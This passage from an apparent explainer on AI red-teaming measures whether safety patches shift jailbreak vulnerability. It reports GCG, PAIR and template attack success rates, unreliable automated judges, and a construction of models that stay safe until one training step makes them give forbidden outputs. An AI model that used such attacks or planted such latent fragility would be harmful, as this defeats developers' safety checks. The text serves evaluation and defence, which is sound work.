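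The last two rows look much more like negative transfer. SafeRL is a version of Qwen3 4B that its developers trained for safety with reinforcement learning. PAIR became less successful against it, but GCG's success rate rose from 36 to 67 per cent on one benchmark and from 28 to 63 per cent on a second, partly overlapping one. According to the researchers, this happened because the safety training used attacks in natural language, while GCG searches for token strings unlike anything in that training.

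This is less alarming when attacks are compared by the computation they need. Although SafeRL became much weaker against one attack, an attacker trying to break half the requests with the least computation would have used templates on either model, and would have needed about 16 per cent more computation for SafeRL. PAIR worked better on SafeRL than on the original model when given little computation, but worse when given more, so testers with different computation budgets could have disagreed about whether the training helped.

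For cybercrime and other illegal activities, templates were more effective per unit of computation against SafeRL than against the original. A developer should therefore split the results by type of harm as well as by attack.

These results don't prove that safety training caused the weakness to GCG. The comparison lacked a control model with the same amount of unrelated training, an automated judge decided what counted as harmful, and the researchers warn that cut-off answers may have affected the results. Computation is also an imperfect measure of effort. *An Interpretable N-gram Perplexity Threat Model for Large Language Model Jailbreaks* (2024) points out that a jailbreak copied from the internet would count as requiring no computation.

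### When the judge is wrong

Most of these measurements use a language model to judge whether an attack succeeded. *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (Mu, 2026) compared six such judges with human labels on two sets of responses. The best, JADES, agreed with the human labels on 92.3 per cent of one set and 95.2 per cent of the other. The JailbreakBench judge agreed on 85.5 per cent of the second set, which contained 330 responses, 73 of them successful attacks. Its published scores imply that it found 55 of those successes and counted 30 failed attacks as successes. It would have reported a success rate of 26 per cent when the true rate was 22 per cent.

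Schwinn, Ladenburger and colleagues (2026), in *A Coin Flip for Safety*, found judges much less reliable than Mu did. Of 6,642 responses that one judge had flagged as harmful, people considered only 1,437 harmful. On a balanced sample of these responses, four other judges did little better than chance. The two studies are compatible, because Mu's first set included plain refusals, which are easy to classify, whereas Schwinn and colleagues looked only at responses that one judge had already flagged. Combining several judges didn't solve the problem, because they sometimes all gave the same wrong answer.

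A judge with a constant error rate would distort the comparison between two versions of a model only slightly. A patch can distort it more by changing how the model writes, which changes the judge's errors. Suppose 20 per cent of attacks succeed both before and after a patch, and the judge detects 90 per cent of those successes. If it wrongly counts 5 per cent of failed attacks as successes before the patch and 11 per cent afterwards, the measured success rate rises from 22 to 26.8 per cent, although the model is no weaker.

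When one successful attempt is enough to count a request as broken, each extra attempt adds another chance of a false alarm. JADES wrongly flagged 5.8 per cent of failed attempts in Mu's first set as successes. If its errors were independent, ten failed attempts on one request would produce at least one false success 45 per cent of the time. In one case, Schwinn and colleagues found that an attack that samples many responses looked the strongest before they corrected for false alarms and the weakest afterwards.

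Developers can check the judge's labels by having people who don't know which model version wrote each response label a random sample from each attack family and version. The sample should include responses the judge called safe, so that people can find successful attacks the judge missed.

### Testing again after every update

Skipping tests after a small patch is not safe in general, even if the developer tested the previous version thoroughly. *Hair-Trigger Alignment* (Bakman, Yaldiz and colleagues, 2026) proves that no amount of testing a fixed model's inputs and outputs can guarantee how it will behave after one more training step.

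The proof uses the fact that different parameters can produce exactly the same behaviour. For example, a toy model might multiply its input by two weights. In one version both weights are 1, and in another they are 0.1 and 10. Both versions return the input unchanged, so no test of their outputs can distinguish them. But in training, each weight changes in proportion to the other. If one step subtracts 0.1 times the other weight from each, the first version's weights both become 0.9, and it multiplies its input by 0.81. The second version's weights become −0.9 and 9.99, and it multiplies its input by about −9. Bakman and colleagues use a larger version of this construction to build a network that behaves well until an update makes it produce a chosen forbidden output.

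They also deliberately trained language models to be fragile in this way. Their fragile version of Llama 3.2 3B gave safe responses to 95.4 per cent of harmful requests in one test, but only 8.5 per cent after a single training step on 32 harmless instructions. The ordinary version barely changed, from 97.5 to 97.3 per cent. When the training step used mathematics problems instead, the fragile version's rate was still 92.3 per cent.

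Bakman and colleagues call it an open question whether ordinary training produces such models. Their theorem means that good results before a patch don't guarantee good results afterwards, so the developer has to run the whole matrix again. The theorem doesn't suggest that patches usually cause damage.

### An experiment that could detect negative transfer

Few of the experiments on language models could separate the effect of a patch from the effect of further training. A better one would start with a model that already resists most attacks and compare three versions of it:

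- the original model
- a control, trained further on ordinary conversations only
- a patched model, trained for the same number of steps on the same conversations, with jailbreaks and refusals in place of some neutral examples.

Suppose an attack family left out of the patch succeeds 20 per cent of the time against the original model and 25 per cent against the patched one. If it also succeeds 25 per cent of the time against the control, further training probably caused the increase. If it succeeds 20 per cent of the time against the control, the patch probably caused it. A fourth version, trained to refuse plainly worded harmful requests, would show whether the increase came from the jailbreak examples or from refusal training in general.

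The researchers would choose the attack families, the weights and the smallest rise that matters before training anything, and publish these choices. If they tested ten unaffected families at the usual 5 per cent significance level, they would have a 40 per cent chance of at least one false alarm. Dividing the significance level by ten corrects for this. *Mind the GAP* (2026), which tests AI agents, applies the same correction to 18 planned comparisons.

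Each attack would get the same amount of computation against every version of the model and would adapt to each version separately. Human red-teamers would get equal time with each version and wouldn't know which one they were attacking. Kaur warns that a hundred prompts from one expert, each based on the model's last response, count as one trial of that expert's method.

A developer also has to repeat the whole training process with different random seeds, because two runs of the same recipe can produce different models. *The Safety Operator* (2026) recommends using the same seeds in each condition and analysing the differences between matched runs, which removes some of the random variation. With five matched pairs whose differences have a standard deviation of 3 points, the 95 per cent margin of error is about 3.7 points. With three pairs it would be about 7.5 points, too wide to detect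 a rise of 5 points.

Finally, the researchers should check that the experiment can find a moved weakness when there is one. They could deliberately make a copy of the model more vulnerable to one family of attacks and see whether testers who don't know which family it is can detect the change.

### How many attempts would it take?

To detect a rise from p<sub>1</sub> to p<sub>2</sub> in the success rate of one attack family, each version of the model needs roughly

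$$n=\frac{(z_{\alpha/2}+z_\beta)^2\,\big[p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)\big]}{(p_2-p_1)^2}$$

independent attempts. For a two-sided test at the 5 per cent level with an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real rise, the two z values are 1.96 and 0.84. A rise from 20 to 25 per cent then gives

$$n=\frac{7.85\times(0.16+0.1875)}{0.05^2}\approx 1{,}091$$

Many test prompts are variations on the same request, so they aren't independent. Kaur applies a standard correction for this, multiplying n by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of variations per request and ρ is the correlation between their results. With ten variations and a correlation of 0.1, the multiplier is 1.9.

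| Design | Attempts per version, per family |
|---|---|
| Independent attempts, one family | 1,091 |
| Ten variations of each request | about 2,070 |
| Ten variations, corrected for testing ten families | about 3,520 |

The last design needs more than 100,000 attempts for three versions and ten families. The researchers could divide these attempts among the training runs, but extra attempts can't make up for too few runs. Testing each version on the same requests can reduce the number of requests needed. Suppose the patch makes 10 per cent of requests newly breakable and protects another 5 per cent, for the same net rise of 5 points. A paired test, which uses only the requests whose result changed, would then need about 470 independent requests instead of 1,091.

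Most published tests are much smaller. With 200 independent attempts per version, the success rate would have to rise from 20 to about 32 per cent for the test to detect the increase as reliably. Many comparisons that found no negative transfer could therefore have missed a moderate amount of it.

Even the full experiment would miss a real 5-point rise one time in five, and it would reveal little about very rare failures. Kaur calculates that if a model gives harmful answers to one prompt in 100,000, testers would need about 300,000 independent prompts to reduce the chance of seeing no harmful answers, and so wrongly clearing the model, to 5 per cent.

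The hardest limit is that nobody can test a patch against attack families that haven't been discovered. Suppose researchers drew ten families at random from all that exist, and found that the patch made the model more vulnerable to none of them. They could be 95 per cent confident only that it had increased vulnerability to fewer than about 26 per cent of all families. In practice they can't claim even that, because they can draw only from families already discovered.
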